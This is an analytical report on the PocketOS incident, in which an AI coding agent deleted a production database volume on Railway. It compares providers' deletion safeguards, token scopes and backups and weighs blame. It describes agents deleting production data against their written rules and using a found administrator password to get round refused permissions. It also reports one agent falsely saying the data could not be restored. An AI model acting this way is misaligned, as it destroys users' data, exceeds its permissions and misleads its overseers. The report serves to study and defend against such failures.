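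Backups are easier to delete. The guide includes a query for listing a volume's backups and a mutation for deleting one, so a program with a sufficiently powerful token could delete them all one by one. The command-line tool can delete several at once and skips the confirmation prompt if the user adds `-y`, according to Railway's documentation of its PostgreSQL commands. The delay Abdelwahab describes may also apply to these deletions, but he mentions it only for deleting a whole volume. Customers can "lock" a backup, which Railway describes only as removing its expiry date, not as protecting it from deletion.

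Restoring a backup can also destroy data. Restoring from the dashboard keeps the old volume, but the command-line tool restores a standalone database in place and overwrites its current data. An agent that tried to repair a broken database by restoring last month's backup could erase a month of records while following the documentation. Railway's PostgreSQL backup guide says a restore removes any backups newer than the one restored, but its general backup page says they stay on the old volume.

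The delay does not protect data deleted inside a database, because the volume stays in use. In *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, nouvic (2026) reported that a database serving more than 200 users had apparently been emptied around 27 April, while Railway was fixing its API. nouvic had no backups, and Railway replied that there was "no recovery path available on our end".

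An agent with a database password can do the same damage with one command. It could also log in to a running service and delete the database's files. In the same changelog as the delay, Railway announced support for standard SSH connections, a common way to control a remote computer, so ordinary file-transfer programs can now work with a service's files. According to Railway's documentation, its own tool blocks AI agents from deleting a volume's files, but a general file-transfer program presumably does not.

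Railway's policy is least clear for projects. Abdelwahab writes that Railway schedules a deleted project for removal after 48 hours and that the customer can undo this from the dashboard. But in its documentation for `railway delete`, the command that deletes a project, Railway warns that "This action is permanent and cannot be undone" and that all the project's data will be deleted. The warning may be out of date, like the one in the API guide, or the grace period may apply only to projects deleted in the dashboard, as it once did for volumes. Until Railway clarifies this, customers would be wise to assume that `railway delete` is permanent.

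### Point-in-time recovery

The most useful addition for these cases is point-in-time recovery, which Railway announced around 28 April in *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL*. The announcement explained that customers could previously restore only from snapshots and could lose up to a day of data. Railway was probably developing such a complicated feature before the PocketOS incident, although the timing of the announcement suggests a response to it. The announcement does not mention the incident.

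PostgreSQL records every change in a log before applying it to the database's files. When point-in-time recovery is on, Railway continuously copies this log to a storage bucket, which holds files separately from the volume. It also makes a full backup of the database every week and a smaller backup every day of what has changed since the full one. According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, the company keeps the last four full backups, which lets customers go back about four weeks. In its original announcement, Railway had promised seven days.

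Suppose a customer loses a table at 15:00 on a Friday. Railway made the last full backup on Sunday and the last daily backup early on Friday. The customer asks for the database as it was at 14:59. Railway creates a new, empty PostgreSQL service, loads Sunday's backup with the changes up to Friday morning, and then replays the log until 14:59. The damaged database keeps running beside the new one, so the customer can copy back the lost table without discarding anything written since.

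MySQL, another widely used database program, got the feature later. Railway offered it to customers in an early-access programme in September (*Changelog #0308*, 2026) and to everyone at the beginning of October (*Changelog #0310*, 2026). It works similarly, with a full backup every day and seven days of history. Customers can restore data from as recently as about a minute ago.

If the connection to the bucket breaks, the PostgreSQL version saves up to 5 GiB of log waiting to be uploaded, then discards it to keep the database running, which leaves a gap in the history. The MySQL version keeps the log on the volume until it can upload it, so the history stays complete but the volume may fill up. If part of the MySQL history is missing anyway, the restored database won't start, which is better than running with rows missing and no warning.

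Railway's current documentation does not limit point-in-time recovery (PITR) to particular plans. In about May, in *Availability of PITR?*, Railway's bot told jakeliddell that the feature was available on the Pro plan and that their database qualified. jakeliddell could not find the button to turn it on and decided to open a support ticket. The bot may have been wrong that the database qualified, because it was pinned to PostgreSQL 18.4 and, according to Railway's current documentation, the feature does not support databases pinned to a minor version. Databases other than PostgreSQL and MySQL still have no equivalent feature, including MongoDB, Redis and single-file databases on a volume.

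The history starts only with the first backup made after a customer turns the feature on. Replicas, the extra copies of a database that take over if the main one fails, don't protect against a mistaken deletion because they copy it along with every other change. In *First-Class Databases on Railway*, Raphaelson recommends replicas for infrastructure failures, and backups and point-in-time recovery for accidental deletions.

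### Would the history survive a deleted volume?

Deleting a volume should leave the history intact, because Railway stores the history in a bucket, not on the volume. Yet the PostgreSQL guide says that if a project or volume is deleted, "only the offsite logical dumps survive", meaning copies that the customer has exported from the database. This makes sense for a deleted project, since the bucket belongs to the project, but for a deleted volume it conflicts with the description of where Railway stores the history. The guide may group the two cases for simplicity, or a customer may have trouble starting a restore once the original volume is gone. Railway should test this and publish the result, which would show whether the feature would help in another case like PocketOS's.

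The guide's instructions for making an offsite copy have a similar problem. The guide says the copy "survives anything happening to the project", but the steps create its bucket in that same project. The guide also says a store outside Railway would work, which is the safer choice.

Someone with enough access can also delete the history directly. When a customer turns the feature off for a standalone database, Railway prepares a change that deletes the bucket holding the history. In the dashboard, the customer can review this change and remove the deletion before applying it. The command-line tool applies the change by default, and `--yes` skips the confirmation prompt. If the tool makes the same change as the dashboard, one command could delete four weeks of history. Railway keeps the bucket when a customer turns the feature off for a database with replicas, so it could presumably keep it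 for standalone databases too.

Another weakness is that the bucket's password allows writing as well as reading, and Railway stores it in the database service's variables. According to Cooper and colleagues, an outsider decrypted some customers' variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, in the October 2026 attack. Someone with the same access could damage a company's recovery history before deleting its database.

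Since September, Railway has offered people and agents the same commands for managing recovery, so an agent can restore a database quickly but can also turn off its protection by mistake. The tool that runs these commands records each one in a file on the user's computer, which could help someone reconstruct what an agent did. A request sent directly to the API, like the one in April, would not appear in that file.

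### Crane's five demands

Crane ended his post with five things he wanted from any company that gives AI agents access to destructive operations. By December 2026, Railway had met none of them in full.

He wanted a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself. Railway instead made the deletion reversible. That would have been enough for PocketOS, but an agent can still take a company offline. Railway has made more progress on his demand for separate backups, although customers have to turn on the most important part themselves. Railway also now advises customers to choose the narrowest scope for their tokens and lets administrators revoke workspace tokens, but neither change limits which operations a token allows.

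The delay goes furthest toward meeting his last demand, that safety should not depend on a system prompt, the standing instructions given to an AI model. Railway's server applies the delay to every request, regardless of which instructions the agent has read or ignored. The company could extend this approach to other operations. In April it already had a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators block certain actions for other members of a workspace, but the feature covered only two ways of making a service public and no deletions.

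| Crane's demand | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that an agent cannot complete | Unmet | One request with a valid token still schedules a volume for deletion. Railway emails administrators afterwards but does not ask them first. |
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | Partly met | Project tokens were already limited to one environment before the incident. Customers still cannot create an API token that allows domain changes but not deletions. |
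| Backups stored apart from the data | Partly met | Railway delays deletion of a volume's backups, and point-in-time recovery uses a separate bucket if the customer turns it on. Wiping a volume still deletes all its backups. |
| Published recovery commitments | Unmet | Railway publishes no general promise about how quickly it will restore lost data or how recent the restored copy will be. |
| Enforcement outside the AI's instructions | Partly met | The server enforces the 48-hour delay on volume deletion. Railway documents no such delay for wiping a volume or deleting a single backup. |

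## How other cloud providers handle deletion and backups

Several of Railway's competitors would also have erased PocketOS's volume after one valid request, but fewer would have deleted its backups too. The closest comparisons are services that, like Railway, rent out a plain disk and leave the customer to run a database on it. Managed databases, where the provider also runs the database program, tend to have more protection. Many of the providers' help pages are undated, so they are better evidence of how the industry worked in 2026 than of its exact state on 24 April.

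### Deleting a disk with one request

Customers can delete a DigitalOcean volume with one API request. In November 2026, seven months after the PocketOS deletion, the company still described this as irreversible. It advised customers to turn off the server using the volume first, but mentioned no check that would make them do so.

Akamai's *Delete a volume*, which covers its Linode cloud service, gives the same warning. Northflank, a developer platform much like Railway, also needs only one API call to delete a volume, and its *Delete volume* mentions no delay and no way to reverse the deletion.

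When a provider says a deletion "cannot be undone", it may mean only that the customer cannot undo it. In Linode's *How Do I Recover a Deleted Block Storage Volume?*, a customer had deleted a volume a few days earlier without a backup. Linode's staff replied that administrators could sometimes restore a deleted volume, but that the chances fell with time. PocketOS was in much the same position that weekend, as it hoped for a recovery but had not been promised one.

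Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out disks, called volumes, through its Elastic Block Store (EBS). Deleting a volume is normally final there too, but according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* (2026), a customer cannot delete one that is attached to a server. PocketOS's live database was using its volume, so a single request like the agent's would have failed, though the agent could have detached the volume and tried again. A staging volume would normally be attached to a server too, so the error might not have made the agent suspect that it had the wrong volume.

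AWS also offers a Recycle Bin, which keeps deleted items for a period the customer chooses. It began accepting volumes five months before the PocketOS deletion, according to AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025). Until then, a customer could recover a deleted volume's data only from a snapshot, as AWS explained in *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?*

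The bin does nothing until the customer creates a rule, which can cover a whole region or only volumes with certain labels. According to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*, a rule can keep a deleted volume for one to seven days. The volume leaves the bin only when someone restores it or the time runs out, so an agent apparently could not empty the bin early, but it might try to remove the rule before deleting anything. AWS's *Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes* (2022) introduced a way for customers to lock their region-wide rules, which prevents this for snapshots and server images, though not explicitly for volumes. The customer pays the normal price for a volume in the bin, which is probably one reason AWS does not switch the bin on for everyone.

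Fly.io is the best evidence that Railway could have done better without asking customers to set anything up. Like Railway, it runs developers' code and attaches disks to it. Its *Volume states* page explains that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 24 hours, whether the customer deleted it with the command-line tool or the API.

### Locks and final snapshots

Managed databases often have deletion protection, a setting that makes the provider refuse to delete the database until someone turns it off. Amazon's managed database service, RDS, has had it since 2018. According to AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), it applies in the dashboard, the command-line tool and the API, so the agent could not have avoided such a lock by calling the API with curl.

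PocketOS's agent might have removed the lock, though. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that one command turns off deletion protection without interrupting the database, so an agent with full permissions could send that command and then delete the database. The lock would still have stopped the single request that PocketOS's agent sent, and an agent that has to turn off something called deletion protection at least gets a clear warning.

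AWS turns this protection on by default for databases that customers create in the console. Customers who create a database another way should check the setting. PlanetScale, a database company, leaves the choice to its customers, according to its *Deletion protection for databases and branches*. Akamai has a lock for Linode servers, still in beta, which customers also have to create. Akamai's *Create a resource lock for a Linode* says several of the steps require a user with unrestricted access to the account. That requirement would stop an agent with a narrow token from completing those steps, but probably not one with a token as powerful as PocketOS's.

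In *mark a droplet as protected*, a DigitalOcean customer asked the company to delete a protected server only after the owner clicked a link in an email. The request, which is still marked as open, is for almost exactly the kind of confirmation that Crane demanded from Railway.

Another protection is a final backup taken just before deletion. A program that deletes an RDS database must either name a final snapshot or explicitly decline one, so an agent can still decline the snapshot but can't skip it by oversight. According to Google Cloud's *Delete instances*, the console for Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, offers a final backup that is selected by default, while the example API request contains only the names of the project and the database.

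A Cloud SQL customer can turn on a setting that requires a final backup at every deletion. Cloud SQL then takes the backup even if the deletion request doesn't mention one. Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview* warns that a request that contradicts the setting can fail. Google keeps the final backup for 30 days unless the customer chooses another period.

Both companies also publish a time limit for asking their support staff to reverse an accidental deletion, six days for RDS and four for Cloud SQL, although neither guarantees success. Crane had no such deadline or procedure to rely on.

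| Service | On by default | Customer must enable or choose | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalOcean volumes | No protection for API requests | None documented | DigitalOcean, 24 November 2026 |
| Linode volumes | None documented | None documented for volumes | Akamai, undated |
| Northflank volumes | None documented | None documented | Northflank, undated |
| Amazon EBS volumes | No deletion while attached to a server | Recycle Bin | AWS, 1 January 2026 |
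| Fly.io volumes | 24-hour delay | Nothing needed for the delay | *Volume states*, undated |
| Amazon RDS databases | Deletion protection, if created in the console | Final snapshot; protection if not already on | AWS, undated |
| Google Cloud SQL databases | Final backup preselected in the console | Final backup at every deletion | Google Cloud, undated |

Railway was therefore not unusual in allowing volumes to be deleted immediately through its API. Its weaker point was that it applied its existing deletion delay only to people using the dashboard. Since the change in April, Railway has compared well with these providers. Its 48-hour window is longer than Fly.io's 24 hours, and customers don't have to set it up in advance, as they do with AWS's Recycle Bin.

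### Backups that outlive the disk

Deleting an AWS EBS volume "has no effect on the snapshots made from it", according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot*. The page's example of a 10 GiB volume helps to explain why. The first snapshot copies all 10 GiB. If 4 GiB then changes, the second snapshot stores only the new 4 GiB and refers to the first for the other 6 GiB. The customer pays for 14 GiB of snapshots in addition to the live volume.

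With copy-on-write snapshots like Railway's, the live volume and both snapshots would take up only about 14 GiB in total, because the second snapshot would share all its blocks with the volume. AWS stores roughly 10 GiB more, but its snapshots don't depend on the volume. They still share blocks with each other, so if the customer deletes the first snapshot, AWS keeps the 6 GiB that the second one uses.

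DigitalOcean's snapshots are also separate from the volume, but someone has to take one before the volume is deleted. DigitalOcean's *Snapshots Features* describes each snapshot as a full copy and says the company backs up snapshots offsite. They stay in the account until the customer deletes them, according to the company's *How to Delete Snapshots*. In a 2019 thread on DigitalOcean's community forum, *Is it possible to take a snapshot of a volume*, a customer asked whether a snapshot could restore a volume that no longer existed, and the answer was yes.

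Fly.io automatically takes a snapshot of each volume every day and keeps it for five days by default, though customers can extend this to up to 60 days. According to its *Manage volume snapshots*, customers can use these snapshots to restore a deleted volume's data. According to *Restoring a deleted volume*, a guide on Fly.io's forum, the command that lists deleted volumes shows them for only about a day, although the snapshots may last longer. After that, a customer who has not noted the volume's identifier could have no obvious way to find a backup that still exists.

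Some providers delete backups together with the resources they protect. Akamai's *Delete a Linode* states that deleting a server also deletes its backups and cannot be undone, although any separate volumes are only detached. Akamai keeps those server backups on different hardware, but this does not preserve them because Akamai deletes them with the server.

Google stores Cloud SQL backups separately from the database, but when a customer deletes the database, Google normally deletes its scheduled and manual backups too. Customers can choose in advance to keep them. If they did not, and Google's support staff recover the database within the four days, the backups are restored with it.

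| Deleted item | What happens to its backups | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EBS volume | Snapshots remain | AWS, undated |
| DigitalOcean volume | Snapshots remain until the customer deletes them | DigitalOcean, 18 December 2024 |
| Fly.io volume | Snapshots remain for their set period | *Manage volume snapshots*, undated |
| Amazon RDS database | Manual snapshots remain; the customer chooses whether to keep automated backups | AWS, undated |
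| Google Cloud SQL database | Deleted unless the customer chose to keep them | Google Cloud, undated |
| Linode server | Deleted with the server | Akamai, undated |

Other companies keep a deleted server's backups for a limited time. Vultr said in April 2026 that it kept the two latest automated backups for up to seven days after a customer deleted a server. In *Snapshots deleted after destroying droplet*, Erickson told a customer that DigitalOcean keeps automated server backups until their normal expiry date.

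Common practice is a weaker defense of Railway's treatment of backups than of its deletion call. Linode and Cloud SQL provide precedents, but for servers and managed databases rather than volumes. AWS, DigitalOcean and Fly.io all keep volume snapshots after the volume is deleted, and a customer coming from any of them could reasonably have expected Railway to do the same.

AWS and DigitalOcean both have API calls for deleting snapshots, so an agent with enough access could delete a volume and then its snapshots one by one. But PocketOS's agent sent only one deletion request, which would not have deleted existing snapshots at either company.

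### How a backup vault works

Google Cloud NetApp Volumes, a storage service for larger customers, can protect backups even from an administrator. According to Google Cloud's *About backups*, the service keeps them in a backup vault, a container separate from the volume. The first backup copies all the data in use to the vault, and later ones copy only what has changed. If someone deletes the volume, the customer can restore a backup to a new one. The vault can also keep its data in another region, which would help if the provider lost a data centre.

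A user with the right permissions can still delete the backups unless the customer gives the vault a minimum retention period, which can be from two to 5,475 days (15 years). Google then refuses to delete any new backup until that period has passed since its creation. The customer can lengthen the period later but cannot shorten it.

If PocketOS had kept its data there, with daily backups and a minimum retention of 14 days, a backup made on the morning of Friday 24 April could not have been deleted before 8 May. The agent could still have destroyed the volume that afternoon, but not the backup, even using a token with full access. Crane would have lost the bookings made since that morning, but he would not have needed Google's engineers to search for his data.

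With this protection, the customer pays for every protected backup until it expires, even one made by mistake. The settings can also conflict. If a schedule keeps 14 daily backups but the vault requires each one to be kept for 30 days, the vault blocks the scheduler from removing the oldest backup after two weeks. A volume can have at most 1,000 backups, so if it reaches that limit and none are old enough to delete, it can't be backed up again until one is.

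Google's documentation is also inconsistent about backups made before the customer sets the minimum. One passage says the rule covers them, and another says customers can still delete them freely. It is safer to assume that the rule protects only new backups.

Google Cloud offers a similar vault for Cloud SQL, and again the customer has to choose it.

### Tokens that can edit domains but not delete disks

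PocketOS wanted a token for managing web addresses. DigitalOcean could have provided one that could not delete volumes. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens*, last edited on 6 May 2026, lists separate permissions for changing domains (`domain:update`) and deleting volumes (`block_storage:delete`), and a customer can select the first without the second.

DigitalOcean's *Release Note* from April 2024 explains that its tokens could previously either read everything or read and change everything. The company therefore fixed much the same weakness two years before the PocketOS deletion.

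Akamai's limits are broader. Akamai's *Manage personal access tokens* describes a form where the customer sets an expiry time and chooses no access, read-only access or read and write access for each product. With such a token, PocketOS could have allowed changes to domains and blocked access to volumes. But a program that needs to create volumes can also delete them, because Akamai treats write access as full access to that product.

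AWS and Google Cloud set permissions by action. AWS's *删除快照*, a Chinese-language guide to deleting old snapshots, includes a sample policy that names the individual operations a program may perform. Google lets customers define a role with or without permission to delete a Cloud SQL database. Northflank lists deleting volumes as a separate permission. These three providers' pages describe a basic control that Railway's API tokens still lacked in December 2026, though the pages are undated, as are Akamai's two.

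A customer can still give a token too much access. DigitalOcean's token page includes a "Full Access" option, which somebody in a hurry might select for a job that needs access only to domains. If an agent found that token in a file, it could use it to delete every volume and snapshot in the account.

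## How responsibility was divided between Railway, PocketOS and the agent

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the deletion, Railway blamed the agent while admitting some faults of its own, and many readers blamed Crane. They mostly agreed on what had happened but disagreed about who should have prevented it.

### What each side argued

Crane wrote that "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors" had made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable". He had used a popular editor with an expensive model and written safety rules. He thought this was what such companies tell developers to do. Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. In a case he cites from December 2025, Cursor's agent kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

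He called Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's, because they're architectural", meaning that they affected every customer who kept production data on Railway. The distinction is fair, because a customer who had never used Cursor could still lose a volume to one API request, as one did on 13 April.

Crane lists the causes as "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" and does not include PocketOS. He comes closest to including it when he writes that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete volumes, but this makes Railway's missing warning the reason the token was stored. On Hacker News, jeremyccrane, presumably Crane, wrote that the company "thought we had protected all API keys" and had trusted the backups of a heavily used provider.

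Railway's two spokesmen gave somewhat different accounts of who was responsible. Cooper described the agent as a "rogue customer AI", which puts the fault on the agent and makes the agent the customer's concern. He also told The Register that Railway honours a deletion request if the caller is properly authenticated. Abdelwahab said the same but conceded problems with the immediate deletion, the process for creating tokens and the disappearing backups. He also wrote that Railway's philosophy has always been that "every action is undo-able". The API was defective by that standard, regardless of who called it.

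Abdelwahab's view of agents weakens Cooper's defence further. He calls the agent a "next word predictor machine" and writes that agents often fail to tell staging from production and tend to keep going after a mistake. If this behaviour is predictable, a company that invites agents onto its platform has reason to prepare for it.

The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of bad software, answered Crane's list with "It's also a PocketOS failure." Its writer faulted the company for leaving a powerful key where an agent could find it, not reading the documentation on backups, and relying on its main host for backups. The writer also criticized Railway, after creating a project token and finding no way to limit what it could do, and called deleting backups along with their volume "a terrible idea". The writer was closer to Railway's position on the missing confirmation step, and compared the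 API to a table saw, which is safe if people use it correctly.

Parts of that case go beyond the evidence. The writer assumes that PocketOS kept the token in source control, the shared record of a company's code, but Crane mentions only a file and Abdelwahab mentions only the user's machine. The writer also infers from the three-month-old copy that PocketOS used to make outside backups and then stopped, but that copy may have been the only one anyone made.

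Some readers on Hacker News were harsher. lmf4lol wrote that "the blame is entirely on the author", and dpark called the company "catastrophically negligent", partly for sharing one volume between staging and production, though nobody has established that it did. ranguna had more sympathy for Crane, who had believed what Cursor said about its safeguards. dabinat thought Crane was considerably more at fault than Railway but still wanted Railway to delay deletions, because people delete things by mistake no matter how many warnings they see.

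### How the press treated Railway

Much of the early coverage relied on Crane's post. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* attributed the phrase "systemic failures" to him, but said in its own words that Railway's API had "hugely amplified" the agent's mistake by wiping the backups. The article, published before the recovery, called the destruction "irretrievable".

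TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* adopts most of what Crane meant by "systemic failures", though it does not use the phrase. It states as fact that Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data, and concludes that the incident showed what can happen when a platform "lacks basic safety features". But it also reports that Railway recovered the data and changed the API to delay deletions. Because it credits Tom's Hardware as its source, it does not independently confirm that article's account of the backups.

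Computing doesn't use the phrase "systemic failures" either. It calls Railway's setup "sub-optimal" and repeats the claim about the backups as fact. But it gives a section to readers who blamed PocketOS, and reports that the recovery took two days. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* is more careful. It also avoids the phrase and attributes most of the charges to Crane, but judges that missing safeguards at Railway "apparently made the fiasco truly possible". It does not report the recovery.

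The Register published statements from Crane, accusing Railway, and Cooper, defending it, and reported that the data had been recovered. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* initially relied on Crane's account, then added an emailed statement from Railway confirming that it had restored the data.

Tom's Hardware, TechRadar and Computing all repeated without qualification Crane's weakest technical claim, that the backups were in the same volume as the data. The Daily WTF doubted that this was literally true, but pointed out that the customer loses the backups either way.

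### Changing one thing at a time

One way to test these positions is to change a single condition and leave everything else as it was on 24 April.

| Change | Would it have stopped the deletion? | Would it have saved the data? | Who controlled it | Had they been warned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token limited to managing domains | Yes | Yes | Railway, which did not offer one | Yes, customers had asked for limits on what tokens could do |
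| A project token for production | Probably not | Probably not | PocketOS | Yes, Railway's documentation described how far each token reached |
| No token on disk | Yes, unless the agent found another login | Yes, on the same condition | PocketOS | Only generally: Railway told customers not to share tokens |
| A 48-hour delay on API deletions | No, the service would still have gone down | Yes, if somebody cancelled in time | Railway | Yes, by the loss on 13 April |
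| Backups that outlast the volume | No | Yes, up to the last backup | Railway | Yes, it had described the weakness itself in 2024 |
| A recent copy outside Railway | No | Yes, up to the last copy | PocketOS | Yes, in Railway's documentation |
| An agent that stopped to ask | Yes, if the person refused | Yes, on the same condition | PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic | Cursor had, by earlier cases; the dangers were also public |

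PocketOS probably could not have stopped the agent by choosing a different API token, because Railway offered none limited to domains. It could have kept the token off the disk, which would have been useful even if Railway had offered tokens with narrower permissions. Hacker News commenter neya pointed out that a token for changing domains can do serious damage to an application that customers use. Someone who misdirects the application's web address can take it offline or send its customers elsewhere.

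An experiment published in November gives some idea of what agents do with credentials they come across. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small AI models tasks on the databases of an imaginary shop. In one set of trials, they restricted each agent's permissions but left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but they seldom found it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20. Agents mostly used it to do something the database had already refused. These models are much weaker than the one PocketOS used, so the rates may not apply to it, but the behaviour is close to what Crane describes.

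The same study supports the case for separate backups. Kaya and colleagues used scripts to apply 22 typical mistakes to four common databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. The minimum backups recommended in the databases' documentation reversed every loss of the tracked data. Copies kept beside the original gave less protection. When agents worked on databases with default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of those the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. The tasks had asked the agents to tidy up or free space, and the copy looked unnecessary.

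How much it helps for an agent to ask permission depends on the person who answers. Anyone reading the agent's command would have seen volumeDelete and a long identifier, but nothing to show that the volume held production data. A developer who, like the agent, believed the volume belonged to staging might have approved the command. People also pay less attention as permission requests pile up, according to an Anthropic analysis cited in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

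It is unclear whether PocketOS's agent was supposed to ask for approval before acting. The Daily WTF notes that Cursor requires approval for actions through outside tools such as Railway's MCP server unless the user has exempted them, and implies that teams like PocketOS turn such protections off. But this agent used curl, and Crane has not said how he had set approvals for ordinary commands. A reader called 83457 quoted a later post from Crane's X account, in which he wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode, which Cursor advertises as read-only until the user approves a plan. If Crane is right, his case against Cursor is stronger than the one in his original article. But that article doesn't mention plan mode, and he has not published a record of the session that could show whether the agent was in it.

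### Why one party's fault does not clear another

The data was lost only because several things went wrong together. The agent chose deletion and found a token that permitted it. Railway's server then acted at once and removed the backups too, and PocketOS had no recent copy anywhere else. Changing any one of these would have saved most or all of the data. Railway could therefore have prevented the loss, as Crane says, and so could Crane, as his critics say.

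*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off their coding agents' requests for approval and whose computers held credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The permissions were as dangerous as PocketOS's, and the deletions were harmless only because the tables were temporary ones that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild.

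lmf4lol's "entirely" treats blame as a fixed amount, so that whatever falls on Crane comes off Railway. But suppose Railway's customers and their agents wrongly delete a hundred volumes in a year, and a 48-hour delay lets them rescue ninety. The customers are still responsible for all hundred mistakes, while Railway's design decides whether those mistakes destroy ten volumes or a hundred.

A delay on deletion exists mainly to catch customers' mistakes, so a customer's mistake does not excuse Railway for lacking a delay. Railway's failure likewise does not excuse Crane for lacking a recent copy with another provider, since companies keep such copies in case their main provider fails.

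This kind of loss has also happened on other platforms. Kaya and colleagues write that in February 2026 a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database at Amazon along with its automated snapshots. The agent had used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources, with an out-of-date record of what existed. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a snapshot they held internally. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database during a declared freeze on changes. It told him the database could not be restored, but the platform's rollback feature restored it. In all three cases the agent's instructions failed to stop it, and the data was recovered through something the agent could not reach. The Amazon case slightly supports Crane's critics, because it shows that a larger provider would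 not have protected a customer who left the same gaps.

Leung and colleagues reach a similar view of shared responsibility by asking whether an insurer could cover such a loss. They score the limits on a company's AI system from zero to three, counting limits enforced by the technology most and human review in part. They give PocketOS zero. They find failures at two layers, since the agent could reach a powerful token and Railway let one request destroy both the data and its backups. They also write that PocketOS had apparently prohibited the agent from touching production. Crane's post does not establish this, because the rule the agent quoted was about git. This does not affect their score, because they do not count written instructions alone as an enforceable limit.

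In their view, the score could improve only with two changes. Production credentials, deletion calls and backups had to be out of the agent's reach or require independent approval, and Railway had to store backups away from the volume. PocketOS could not have made both changes alone while it stayed with Railway.

An insurer that paid PocketOS might try to recover the money from a supplier such as Railway or Cursor, depending on the contracts and any liability caps in them. But PocketOS might have had trouble getting paid. Leung and colleagues note that policies covering data restoration commonly require customers to isolate their backups, and PocketOS had no recent backup that would have met that condition.
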